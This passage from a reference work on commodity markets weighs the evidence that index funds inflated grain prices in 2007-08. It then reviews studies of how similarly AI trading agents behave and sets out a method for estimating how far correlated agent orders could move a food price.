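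This is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, at least in wheat. Defenders who argue that the effect took time to build up still have to explain why two years of heavy buying did so little and why the price rose sharply after the buying had stopped.

Calendars can mislead, so most researchers have used a formal version of the same idea, the Granger causality test. It asks whether knowing what a group of traders did last week improves a forecast of this week's price. Take 100 weeks of wheat prices and suppose that past prices alone are no help, so that the best forecast is always "no change". Now sort the weeks by what index traders did the week before. If the price rose by an average of 1 percent after the 50 weeks in which they bought, and fell by 1 percent after the 50 in which they sold, their trades helped to forecast it. If the two averages are the same, they did not. With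 real data the researcher estimates

R(t) = a + b·R(t−1) + c·X(t−1) + error,

where R is the percentage change in the price in week t and X is the traders' position or the change in it. The test is whether c differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

A positive result does not prove that the buying caused the price rise, because fund managers may have read a drought forecast and bought a week before everybody else. The test can also miss a rise that buying did cause. Suppose an index fund buys 10,000 contracts on a Wednesday, which pushes wheat up 2 percent within the hour, and the price stays there. Because the price does not move the following week, c comes out at zero.

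Most tests have found no evidence that speculators' positions drove prices. Irwin and colleagues report 30 tests, covering ten farm futures contracts and three types of trader, of which five were significant. The published probabilities imply a threshold of 10 percent, at which chance alone would produce about three. But the data run from 1995 to 2006, so they end before the spike. Irwin also reports a test he ran with Sanders that covers the spike, using 296 weeks of index positions in corn, soybeans and two kinds of wheat from January 2004 to September 2009. The positions did not help forecast prices in any of the four markets. In *Index Trading and Agricultural Commodity Prices* (2011), Capelle-Blancard and Coulibaly tested 12 markets jointly, which makes an effect easier to detect, and also concluded that index positions did not cause price changes.

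Robles and colleagues are often cited on the other side. They used monthly spot prices of wheat, corn, soybeans and rice, and six measures of speculation. For five of the measures, they ran the test on overlapping 30-month periods, each starting a month after the previous one, until they reached May 2008. Neither trading volume nor open interest helped to forecast any of the four prices. The ratio of volume to open interest helped to forecast wheat and rice prices in some periods, and index traders' net position did so for corn.

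They call their own evidence "far from conclusive", and it is weaker than it looks. They ran more than 900 tests across five measures, four crops and nearly 50 overlapping periods, so some would be positive by chance. Two of the positive results, in corn and soybeans, involve speculators' short positions, which are bets on a falling price, so they are unlikely to push a price up.

Gilbert and Pfuderer report somewhat stronger results from 313 weeks of data between 2006 and 2011. Index positions helped forecast prices in corn, soybean oil and live cattle, but not in either of the two wheat markets. They suspect the test works better in markets with less trading, where prices respond more slowly.

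### Could the tests have found an effect?

The best objection to all these negative results is that the tests might have missed a real effect. Frenk (2010), in *Review of Irwin and Sanders 2010 OECD Reports*, makes this objection on behalf of Better Markets, a group that campaigned for tighter limits on speculation. He says commodity prices are too volatile for the method and a one-week lag is too short. He quotes the economist Kenneth Singleton, who thought the effects of index money would probably build up over longer periods than the few days most studies examine.

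A rough calculation supports the point about volatility. Suppose wheat prices typically move 5 percent in a week for reasons unrelated to index traders, and index traders' buying adds 15 percent spread evenly over half a year, or about 0.6 percent a week. A researcher would need close to 300 weeks of equally steady buying to distinguish this effect clearly from the other price movements, but half a year has only 26. The test could therefore miss an effect large enough to matter to a grain importer.

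Frenk is less persuasive when he says that anyone can see the relationship in a chart. His charts show money and prices rising together in the years to 2008, but the wheat figures for 2004–06 do not show them moving together. Some researchers have also looked for effects over longer lags. CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts, quotes one peer-reviewed study of grain markets in which long-horizon regressions generally failed to find an effect of index positions on prices. But a longer horizon leaves fewer separate periods to compare, so noise is a problem for these tests too.

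Better data should help more than a longer lag. Aulerich, Irwin and Garcia (2014), in *Bubbles, Food Prices, and Speculation*, point out that the public figures are weekly, start in 2006, when much of the buying was over, and combine contracts for all delivery months. They obtained the CFTC's confidential records, which show each large trader's position at the end of every day, and tested 1,147 days from 2004 to 2009 in 12 markets. They looked separately at the days when index traders sell expiring contracts and buy later ones, because those traders' trades are largest then.

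The study has not settled the argument. Irwin summarises an early version as finding no link between daily index positions and price changes. Gilbert and Pfuderer say it found one in feeder cattle, lean hogs and Kansas City wheat. Both accounts can be right if Irwin is describing the general pattern and Gilbert and Pfuderer the exceptions. Either way, the effect is absent from the largest grain markets, where any effect on world food prices would have to originate.

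Even daily data may be too infrequent, because the price in a busy market responds to an order at once. Most of the effect would therefore appear on the same day or in the same week. Gilbert and Pfuderer found that index traders tended to buy in weeks when the price rose. From 2006 to 2011, the correlation was 0.145 in corn, 0.179 in wheat and 0.368 in soybeans. Squaring these figures shows that about 2, 3 and 14 percent of the variation in price goes along with index trading.

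These correlations alone cannot show whether index investors moved prices or followed them, because rising prices also attract investors. One way around this is to use only the part of each week's index trading that earlier data predicted, since that week's price cannot have caused it. With a method of this kind, Gilbert estimated that index positions raised corn, soybean and wheat prices by 12 to 15 percent in the first half of 2008. This is the most useful number in the literature, because Granger tests do not estimate the size of the effect. However, it has not held up equally well for all three crops. In *Food prices, food price volatility and the financialization of agricultural futures markets*, Gilbert describes later work with Pfuderer that found clear effects in soybeans and soybean oil but, with the same kind of method, none in corn or soft wheat, the type traded in Chicago.

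### Did prices rise more where there was more index money?

Comparing markets avoids some of the trouble with timing. If index money inflated prices, they should have risen more in markets with a lot of it than in markets with little or none. Irwin and colleagues made this comparison for January 2006 to April 2008.

| Commodity | In the popular indexes? | Price change |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | Yes | +175% |
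| Soybean oil | Yes | +172% |
| Wheat (Chicago) | Yes | +159% |
| Soybeans | Yes | +120% |
| Cotton | Yes | +36% |
| Lean hogs | Yes | +11% |
| Live cattle | Yes | −5% |
| Feeder cattle | Yes | −9% |
| Rice | No | +168% |
| Milk | No | +37% |
| Edible beans | No futures market | +78% |
| Apples | No futures market | +58% |

Rice prices rose as much as corn prices, even though rice futures held almost no index money. Livestock markets often had the largest share of index money, yet their prices barely moved.

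The rice comparison is the stronger of the two. It proves that a staple food could nearly triple in price without index traders, though it does not prove that they added nothing to the price of wheat. The livestock comparison is flawed because expensive corn raises the cost of fattening young steers, so feedlots would have offered less for feeder cattle whatever index traders were doing. Beans and apples are useful examples, but Irwin and colleagues say they picked comparison markets that they expected to have little connection with the indexed crops, rather than choosing at random.

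A more systematic version uses every market in every period. Irwin describes a study in which he and Sanders checked 12 farm markets week by week from 2006 to 2008 to see whether those with more index money had larger price rises afterwards. Those markets did in the third quarter of 2008, but had smaller rises in the second quarter of 2007. On average, markets with a larger index share had slightly smaller price rises, but the difference could have been due to chance. The study covered only 12 markets, and several of them move together, so it also can't rule out a modest effect.

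Speculators' buying can also be compared with hedgers' selling. Between the first quarters of 2006 and 2008, speculators and index traders added about 234,000 corn contracts on the buying side, while hedgers added about 525,000 on the selling side. Irwin and colleagues take this to mean that the new buyers were providing a service that farmers and merchants wanted. But hedgers' selling could also have grown because index buying drove up the price of corn and farmers rushed to lock in the high price. In live cattle, however, speculative buying grew by 68,000 contracts and hedgers' selling by only 16,000, so other speculators had to take the other side of most of the new contracts.

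Tang and Xiong compared indexed and other commodities in a different way, by testing whether their prices moved together more than before. They used daily futures prices for 28 commodities. Index investors buy or sell the whole basket at once, so their trades should push the prices of unrelated commodities in the same direction. Throughout the 1990s and early 2000s, the average correlation between different groups of commodities was below 0.1 for indexed commodities and about the same for the others. In 2009 it was above 0.5 for indexed commodities and about 0.2 for the others. Ethanol can't explain why cotton and coffee prices follow oil prices, though it might explain why corn prices do.

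This is the best evidence that index traders had some effect on prices, but it is not evidence that they made food more expensive. If index buying raises wheat and oil prices by 1 percent on Monday and index selling lowers both by 1 percent on Tuesday, the two prices are perfectly correlated, but neither is higher on Wednesday.

Gilbert and Pfuderer doubt even the connection with indexes. In their monthly data, the correlation with oil rose most clearly in grains and oilseeds, where biofuels would have an effect, and not in coffee, cocoa or sugar, which are also in the indexes. The difference between daily and monthly prices may explain part of the disagreement. In daily data, exposure to index trading is associated with prices that overshoot and then reverse, but only in indexed commodities. Movements that reverse within days would show up in Tang and Xiong's correlations but mostly disappear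 from monthly averages.

Another cross-market test examines the shape of the price path. In a bubble, each rise attracts more buyers, so the price climbs at an accelerating rate before it collapses. Gilbert and Pfuderer report tests for this pattern in 13 food commodities. In 2007–08 it appeared in corn, two kinds of wheat, rice, soybeans and soybean oil, but not in any of the livestock or tropical crops. Rice again showed the pattern despite having no index money, and cattle did not show it even though index funds had invested in them. A real shortage also produces accelerating prices when grain stores are running out, so "bubble" in these studies does not mean that the price was wrong.

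### Did grain pile up?

A lasting price rise caused by speculation should increase grain stocks, but Irwin and colleagues point out that stocks of corn, wheat and soybeans fell. Many economists found this the most convincing argument against a bubble.

Data on grain stocks are more convincing evidence against a large bubble than a small one. If speculation had doubled the price of wheat for long enough for farmers to respond, then with the same elasticities as before, about 15 percent of a year's crop would have had to go into storage, which nobody could overlook. Even if the doubling had lasted only one season, 5 percent would have had to be stored. But a 15 percent price increase lasting one season would have required storing only 0.75 percent of the crop. Errors in the statistics could hide that amount. A poor harvest that was reducing stocks at the same time could also hide it, because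 stocks may have fallen by less than they would have without the speculation.

Gilbert and Pfuderer add that farmers and shoppers respond slowly, so unsold grain does little to stop a bubble that lasts for weeks or months. The stock figures therefore count heavily against the strong form of the Masters hypothesis but hardly at all against the weak form.

### How much of the spike can index traders account for?

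Reviewers have mostly sided with the sceptics. CAIA summarises a survey by Matthias Will and three colleagues of 35 studies published between 2010 and 2012. They found little evidence that financial speculation had raised the level or volatility of farm prices, and called the public concern a false alarm. Only ten of the 35 studies were peer-reviewed, and Irwin or Sanders co-wrote six of those.

Overlapping data matters more than overlapping authorship. Most of these researchers used the same weekly CFTC reports on much the same markets, so their 35 results are not independent evidence. Counting how many studies found an effect is also a poor way to combine weak tests. If an effect is real but each study has only a one in five chance of detecting it, about 28 of the 35 would miss it.

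The timing, the rice price and the stock figures do not have this problem, because they do not depend on detecting a small effect in noisy data. Together they make it very unlikely that index traders were the main cause. A smaller effect remains possible, and the evidence for it is strongest for soybeans. If index buying had inflated the April 2008 wheat price by Gilbert's 15 percent, wheat would have cost $7.79 a bushel without it instead of $8.96, which is still 125 percent more than in January 2006. An effect that explains so little of the spike could still have done real harm. The difference of $1.17 a bushel is $43 a tonne, so a country that had to buy a million tonnes that spring would have paid an extra $43 million.

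The evidence on volatility goes against Masters's claim that index traders used up the market's willing sellers. Gilbert and Pfuderer report that changes in index positions, if anything, reduced price volatility in corn, soybeans, soybean oil and two kinds of wheat.

### What carries over to trading agents

Investigators could use the same tests on a food price spike that involved trading agents, and the simplest tests would probably be the strongest again. They could check whether the agents' trading grew before the price rose, whether prices also jumped in markets that agents had not entered, and, if the spike lasted months, whether food stocks grew.

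All but the last of these tests need records of who was trading before the spike began. Weekly public figures on index traders start in 2006, and even the CFTC's special collection for some grain markets goes back only to 2004, so researchers had to reconstruct the early years from confidential files. Because each index published a list of its commodities, they could compare those commodities with ones outside the index. Trading agents have no such list, and a user can set one to trade in a new market in an afternoon.

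The effect of agents' buying on prices is easier to detect when they buy quickly. A market that moves 5 percent in a typical week of some 5,000 trading minutes moves only about 0.07 percent in a typical minute, if the changes are independent. A burst of buying that raised wheat prices by half a percent in a minute would therefore stand out clearly, while the same rise spread over a week would be indistinguishable from ordinary price movements. But investigators would need order records that identify agents to attribute the buying to them.

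It would be harder to work out whether trading agents caused a price rise than whether index funds did. Index investors mostly bought for reasons unrelated to grain, such as to spread their risks, so their orders were not a response to the latest crop report. Agents respond to news and prices within seconds. If wheat prices and agents' purchases rise together after a report, the agents may have moved the price, or both may have responded to the same figures. Outages at companies that host popular models could help separate these explanations. During an outage, some agents stop trading for reasons unrelated to wheat, so a researcher could compare how prices respond to similar news with and without them.

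The main theoretical defence of index funds does not apply to autonomous trading agents. Irwin and colleagues argue that badly informed traders can hold a price away from its proper level only if nobody can predict their next trades, because otherwise better-informed traders will bet against them. Index funds publish their rules and often the dates of their trades. In February 2009 a large oil fund was due to move 80,000 contracts from one month to the next on a date it had announced. Other traders traded ahead of it, and the gap between the two months' prices widened from $4 to $5.98 a barrel before the close. The fund's predictability cost its investors money, but it also makes it hard for such a fund to distort prices for long.

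Agents do not announce their trades, so a grain merchant who sees wheat rising without any news cannot tell whether 500 copies of one model have misread a report or somebody knows about a failed harvest. Selling into the rise is risky if more copies may be about to buy, so the merchant may prefer to wait. Agents can also sell as fast as they buy, so their positions need not build up over months as the index funds' did. The finding that index money calmed prices is not reassuring here, because it is based on investors who kept their positions through bad weeks and had no program to trigger sales.

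## Measuring how alike AI trading agents behave

A futures price moves most when many orders arrive on the same side. To judge whether trading agents make this more likely, an assessor has to measure how similar their orders are, after allowing for any good reasons the agents have to agree. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) give the most complete method so far in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, and tested it on language models in simulated markets.

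### Why similar agents don't average out

They divide each order into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a residual, which is everything else:

order = λ × gap + residual.

The gap is the true value minus the price, and λ is the number of contracts the agent trades per dollar of gap. Suppose wheat is worth $6.00 a bushel and trades at $5.80. An agent with a λ of 50 would buy 10 contracts because of the $0.20 gap. If it buys 13, the residual is 3. Those extra contracts might come from a habit of following recent price rises, from a news story or from having too much cash in the account. A residual isn't necessarily a mistake, but it is unrelated to the gap, so it may push the price away from the true value.

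If one agent's residual is a purchase of three contracts and another's is a sale of three, they cancel. How much cancels in a large group depends on ρ, the average correlation between two agents' residuals, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's residual. The variance of the average of N residuals is the sum of the covariances of every residual with every other and with itself, divided by N². That sum has N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², so

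variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second stays the same because it does not contain N. Each residual is in effect the sum of a common part, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that agent. The agent-specific parts cancel out in the average because some are purchases and others are sales. The common part is the same in every order, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

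Ross and colleagues found a σ² of 0.021 and a floor, ρσ², of 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48 (0.010 ÷ 0.021). With 100 agents, the first term falls to 0.0001, but the variance of the average is still 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if the agents were independent.

The same result can be put as a number of independent agents. If n independent agents have an average with this variance, then σ²/n equals the expression above, and solving for n gives

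n = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For 100 agents with a ρ of 0.48, n is 100 ÷ 48.5, or about two. It is still about two for a million agents, because n cannot exceed 1/ρ.

The correlation between accounts' residual orders, ρ, affects how many contracts end up on one side of a futures market. Suppose 500 accounts each have residual orders with a standard deviation of 20 contracts. If the residuals are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 450 contracts. If ρ is 0.48, it is about 6,900. Estimating how far such an imbalance would move the price of a storable crop requires a separate calculation.

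### Seven models and 64 scenarios

The figure of 0.48 comes from an experiment in which seven language models each responded to 64 market scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues put each scenario to each model five times, averaged the answers and used the gap to predict the averages. They then compared the part of each model's averages that the gap did not predict across the 21 pairs of models.

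More capable models had more similar residuals. Capability here means general ability, measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A pair's average capability and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 58 percent of the variation in similarity using MMLU-Pro scores and 47.5 percent using Chatbot Arena scores. Sharing a provider made no significant difference in either case.

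Ross and colleagues' experiment is too small to support their conclusion that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of similarity. The eight models they list come from four companies, two from each, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. With so few pairs, the experiment could miss a large provider effect. The link with capability is also less certain than its p-values of 0.001 or less suggest, because each model appears in six pairs and one unusual model could affect all six.

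A higher correlation does not always mean more risk, because the floor is ρ multiplied by σ². If better models raised ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 but halved σ² from 0.04 to 0.02, the floor would stay at 0.012. Ross and colleagues make this point, but their regression covers only ρ. It therefore supports the claim that better models act more alike, but does not show whether a market full of them would be riskier.

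The 0.48 is based on averages of five answers, which removes some of the randomness in a single order. Individual agents on different models would therefore probably agree less than this, though agents that share a model could agree more. The residual also includes reactions to trends and analysts' views, so two models that both buy when analysts turn optimistic count as correlated even if the analysts are right.

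### When agreement helps and when it hurts

In the second experiment, Ross and colleagues put agents into a simulated market for a single asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. The agents traded alongside noise traders, which bought and sold at random, and a market maker. The researchers replaced more and more of the noise traders with agents running on the same language model, and measured the average distance between the price and the true value.

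That distance shrank steadily as the agents' share grew, for all three models tested. When agents had replaced all the noise traders, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, had the largest error because it traded most cautiously on the gap. Ross and colleagues call the outcome mixed because the average error fell but peak instability grew.

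So agents that act alike can make prices more accurate. But each agent in this market received a slightly noisy estimate of the asset's true value, which nobody can give a wheat trader. The agents were also compared with noise traders, who know nothing about that value and so are easier to improve on than farmers, merchants and funds.

In the third experiment, all the agents read the same market commentary in every round. When the commentary was mixed in tone, they still priced the asset better than noise traders did. When all of it was false and pointed the same way, the pricing error grew with the agents' share of the market and reached five to seven times the level in a market with only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100 percent to 42 to 68 percent, depending on the model.

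This is the most worrying result in the paper, and it has little to do with the 0.48, because agents with quite different habits would also go wrong together if they all believed the same false text. The experiment had no version in which only some agents read the commentary, so it cannot show how much a few better-informed agents would have helped.

### Other measurements of similarity

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to a market in which ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, traded on the answers to quiz questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. This number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 with anywhere from 5 to 40 copies. The ten-copy market was right 67.6 percent of the time,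 no better than the 70.2 percent a single copy achieved alone.

Begin and colleagues also looked for the cause. Developers often finish a model's training by showing it pairs of answers and rewarding the one people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. This fits one explanation Ross and colleagues offer for their own result, that such training pushes capable models towards the same kind of response. However, ten people taking this quiz would also tend to get the same questions wrong, and Begin and colleagues did not test any people for comparison.

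Agents also behave more alike when they read the same documents. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song ran agents that could not communicate on past cryptocurrency prices and varied only how many of their retrieved documents were the same. The average correlation between their actions was 0.04 with no documents in common and 0.41 with all documents in common. At those correlations, 100 agents are equivalent to 20 independent agents in the first case and about two in the second. Opinions can have a similar effect. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models rating stocks from analysts' reports gave less varied answers when they saw the analyst's own rating.

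The highest correlation comes from a study of real stocks, *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which collected daily recommendations on 24 large US companies from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. On 189 occasions, all three models recommended buying or selling the same stock on the same day. In over 95 percent of these cases they all recommended buying, even after the market had fallen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones.

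That number exaggerates how alike the models are. When all three recommend buying, they will all be right or all be wrong, whatever their reasons. Zhang also left out recommendations to hold, so the comparison omits any day on which one model recommended holding and another recommended buying. The models were no more bullish than the researcher, who recommended buying 830 times out of 833. A constant lean towards buying would in any case resemble the index funds of 2003–08 more than a sudden burst of orders.

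| Study | What it compares | Setting | Correlation | Independent agents per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Residual orders, different models | Invented scenarios | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Begin and colleagues | Errors, same model | Quiz | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | Errors, different models | Quiz | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Song | Trades, no shared documents | Past cryptocurrency prices | 0.04 | 20.2 |
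| Song | Trades, all documents shared | Past cryptocurrency prices | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Zhang | Errors, different models | Real stocks | 0.96 | 1.0 |

The last column applies the formula to 100 agents, though none of these studies had that many. The correlations are not strictly comparable, since some are between orders and others between errors. Even so, a correlation of 0.4 makes 100 agents equivalent to only two or three independent ones, so for an assessor, whether ρ is near 0.4 or near 0.04 matters much more than its exact value.

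### Results that point the other way

Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave models from six AI companies the same 2023 and 2024 news headlines about US companies. The models' scores differed considerably, with a standard deviation between 12 and 39 percent of the average score, depending on the measure. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models predicted that the share price would rise the next day and two predicted that it would fall. Most of the models were older than those in the other studies. If similarity grows with capability, repeating the test with current models should produce less disagreement.

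Agents may also copy other traders less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated, with language models, an experiment in which financial professionals received a private hint about an asset's value and could see earlier trades. The models followed their own hint in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The models ignored their hint and relied on earlier trades in up to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals. Such copying is one cause of price bubbles, so this result is encouraging. But each agent in the experiment had its own hint, whereas 500 agents reading the same crop report would all share one. Hansen and Lee say they did not study the risk from shared models.

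Language models' forecasts also seem to reflect some information that existing traders lack. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a test on prediction markets, the correlation between the models' errors and the market price's errors was only 0.19 to 0.41. New agents could therefore add variety to a market at first, even if they are similar to one another, and reduce it later when they do most of the trading.

### Evidence from real trading

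Outages at a popular AI provider let researchers test this outside the laboratory. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages during US stock trading hours in 2023 and 2024, comparing each with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Retail trading fell by 5.6 percent during outages, so some retail investors were evidently using ChatGPT. Stocks also moved together less, with the largest common factor explaining 11.4 percent of the movement in prices, compared with 17.0 percent at normal times. Volatility was 9 percent lower.

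He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. The evidence for similar orders is weaker than the evidence for similar prices. If ChatGPT put more investors on the same side, the gap between their purchases and sales should have narrowed during outages, but it did not change significantly. He also had no records of individual accounts, so the link between using ChatGPT and trading alike is indirect. And these investors were asking a chatbot for advice, which they could ignore or act on later.

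A second study of outages, *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, found that prices absorbed information more slowly without ChatGPT. Both results can be true. In the second study's theoretical model, language models first make prices more accurate by adding information, then less accurate as more traders adopt them, because the errors become more alike. Nobody has shown where that turning point lies in a real market.

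### Whether using different models helps

Regulators might make agents somewhat less alike by encouraging firms to use different models. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 within a model family and 0.40 between families. Different instructions brought the correlation nearly as low. When they told ten copies of one model to reason in different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, it fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without making the answers less accurate. In simulated markets, Wang and Saxena (*Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, 2026) likewise found that different instructions or separate schedules made agents act together less, while mixing three models hardly helped.

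The number of models in use can also be a poor guide to the variety of orders, because agents running on one model can place most of the orders for a while. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents from each of three small model families and changed only the wording of a news story about layoffs. With a plain version, agents running on Mistral placed 17.5 percent of the orders in that round. When the story also explained the layoffs, they placed 57.4 percent, and across 30 markets the balance of orders went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

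This doesn't always affect the price. With a story about a company issuing new shares, the mix of agents also changed greatly, but the balance of orders moved only from 29 net sales to 26, because the changes offset each other. An assessor would have to look at the orders themselves to tell the two cases apart.

Agents that appear different may rely on the same model for part of their work. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), the agents in charge of trading came from four model families, but they delegated their research to the same few models. GPT-5.5 alone handled at least 60 percent of the recorded research steps. A label naming only the model that placed the order would not show this overlap.

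### Shared information in crop markets

Traders get much of their information about a crop from a few sources. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) releases its estimates of world supply and demand to everyone at once, at noon Washington time, once a month. Forecasts of rain and heat in the growing regions rely heavily on a handful of government weather models, which private firms adapt and resell. Satellite estimates of yields often start from the same free American and European images, which show how green the fields are. News agencies report on all of these. An agent that reads about a drought in a forecast, a satellite estimate and a news story may therefore count the same evidence three times.

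Ross and colleagues show why this limits how much using different models can help. They split the variance of the residual into a part shared by all agents, a part shared by agents in the same model family, and a part unique to each agent. The correlation between agents from different families is the share of the total variance that all agents have in common. If the quiz results of Begin and colleagues carried over to trading, 40 percent of the variance would be common to all agents, 28 percent would be common to those in the same family, and 32 percent would be unique to each agent. Giving every agent a different model would mean that agents no longer shared the 28 percent, but a million agents would still be equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones.

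Sharing a source is harmless, and even useful, when the source is right. If the USDA correctly reports a fall in wheat stocks, agents that all buy at once bring the price to its proper level sooner. But if the USDA understates stocks by two million tonnes, agents that read the report perfectly will also all buy, and the price will be too high until somebody notices the error. Testing the models beforehand would not reveal this problem, because the error is in the USDA's data.

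Human traders also read the same reports, so grain markets already have some of this shared error. Agents would add to it if they replaced traders who have information beyond those reports. A merchant who buys from 200 farmers may doubt a USDA estimate because that week's deliveries don't match it. An agent working only from public data can't make that check, though a merchant could give its own agent the delivery records.

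None of the studies above tested agents on crop reports or in a grain market. Ross and colleagues built a market with one asset and no harvest, storage or hedgers, and no real money was at stake. They ran each setting only three or five times, with one language model at a time. Xia and colleagues recommend treating such simulations as a source of hypotheses, which seems right for the error of five to seven times the baseline. The variance formula is arithmetic and holds in any market, but the value of ρ for grain remains uncertain.

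An assessor could estimate how alike trading agents behave fairly cheaply. Since nobody knows the true value of wheat, the test would use invented crop reports, in which the assessor decides how far each figure departs from what traders expected. Each agent would see every report several times, and a decision not to trade would count as an order of zero. The assessor would subtract each agent's response to the surprise in the figures, then measure how strongly the residuals correlate between agents that share a model and instructions, agents that share only the model, and agents that share neither. Human grain traders should take the same test, because a correlation of 0.4 between agents would be much less alarming if people showed the same correlation.

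## Estimating how far similar trades could push a food price

An assessor who knows how correlated agents' orders are needs three more numbers to estimate a price move: how many accounts there are, how much each one trades, and how far the price moves for a given amount of net buying. The result is a rough stress estimate of the damage a burst of similar orders could do. It is not a forecast, because nobody has measured these inputs for agents in a grain market.

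### An example with fifty accounts

Suppose 50 accounts each buy or sell 2,000 wheat contracts on the same morning, and 20,000 contracts of net buying raise the price by 1 percent. At 540.5 cents a bushel, each account is trading about $54 million of wheat, so these are large funds. Each is as likely to buy as to sell. The average imbalance is therefore zero, and its typical size is the standard deviation of the sum:

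typical imbalance = 2,000 × √(50 × [1 + 49ρ]),

where ρ is the correlation between any two accounts' orders.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that two accounts trade the same way | Typical imbalance (contracts) | Typical price move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14,100 | 0.7% |
| 0.04 | 52% | 24,300 | 1.2% |
| 0.48 | 74% | 70,000 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100,000 | 5.0% |

The 0.48 correlation comes from language models answering invented market scenarios, so it may not hold for grain. The imbalance grows roughly with the square root of the correlation, so making agents more varied would reduce price moves proportionally less than it reduces the correlation. Halving the correlation from 0.48 to 0.24, for example, only reduces the typical move from 3.5 to 2.5 percent.

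For comparison, the December 2021 corn contract's largest one-day move was a 7.29 percent rise on 30 June 2021, according to CME Group's *Understanding major USDA reports* (2022). That day the USDA reported 92.7 million acres of corn, fewer than the 93.8 million analysts had expected. A 3.5 percent move is about half as large, with no news about the crop to justify it.

### Where the inputs come from

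The number of accounts and the size of their orders are round figures chosen for the example. The CFTC could replace them with real figures from the exchange's order records if it knew which accounts ran agents. It should also count the accounts that don't trade. If only 25 of the 50 trade, all in the same direction, the price moves by 2.5 percent instead of 5. An assessor could first estimate the correlation from the test on invented crop reports and later check it against the same accounts' real orders.

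Price impact is the input most likely to be badly wrong. The first wheat illustration in this reference assumed that 1,000 contracts would move the price by two cents. At that rate, 20,000 contracts would move it by 7.4 percent, and the 3.5 percent in the table would become 26 percent. The rate used in the table is also an assumption. A researcher with order records could estimate the true rate by comparing each minute's price change with that minute's net buying.

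The estimate would probably be a range. In other markets, price impact usually grows more slowly than order size, often roughly with its square root. Under the square-root rule, 70,000 contracts would move wheat by 1.9 percent instead of 3.5 percent. Price impact also changes with market conditions. Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil* found that orders waiting near the current price of the main US stock index future almost vanished within about two weeks in April 2025. This does not show how large the price impact would be in wheat, but it suggests that an assessor should estimate it from the worst days rather than the average.

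### What could enlarge the first move

The example so far covers only the first orders. In a real market, other traders respond to the price change, and some of them push the price further.

Trend-followers buy because the price has risen. Suppose they buy 4,000 contracts for every 1 percent rise, and this buying raises the price another 0.2 percent. That increase attracts more buying, which adds 0.04 percent, and so on. The total rise is the initial rise divided by (1 − 0.2), so an initial rise of 3.5 percent becomes about 4.4 percent.

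Margin calls add to the buying by forcing some traders who have sold futures to buy them back. With corn at $4.50 a bushel, a 3.5 percent rise costs these traders about $790 a contract, more than half of the $1,430 deposit in the earlier corn example. If brokers have to buy back 2,000 contracts for every 1 percent rise, the feedback increases from 0.2 to 0.3 and the total move increases to 5 percent. Some of this buying would come later, because the clearing house usually gives retail clients a day to respond (Filimonov, Bicchetti and colleagues, 2013, *Quantification of the high level of endogeneity and of structural regime shifts*). Stop-loss orders, which close a position automatically at a set price, act at once.

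Finally, suppose market makers halve the amount they offer to trade, so that every order moves the price twice as far. The first move is now 7 percent, and the feedback doubles to 0.6. The total is 7 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 17.5 percent. Halving the depth has more than tripled the total move, which is why a market can seem stable and then suddenly become unstable. The exchange's daily price limit would normally stop trading before the price moved that far.

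Other traders sell when the price rises. If grain merchants sell 6,000 contracts for every 1 percent rise, they fully offset the trend-followers and forced buyers, and the estimated move returns to 3.5 percent, or 7 percent with half the depth. A stress estimate will be too high if it leaves these sellers out and too low if it assumes they will always sell.

There is good evidence, though not from grain markets, that market makers withdraw under stress. Raman, Robe and Yadav compared algorithmic and human traders in abnormally stressful periods in *Man vs. Machine*. The algorithms traded less, posted fewer new offers and charged more for them. *Liquidity Providers In Extreme Periods* (2024) found that high-frequency programs in crude oil futures cut back more than people did when unusually large information shocks hit the market.

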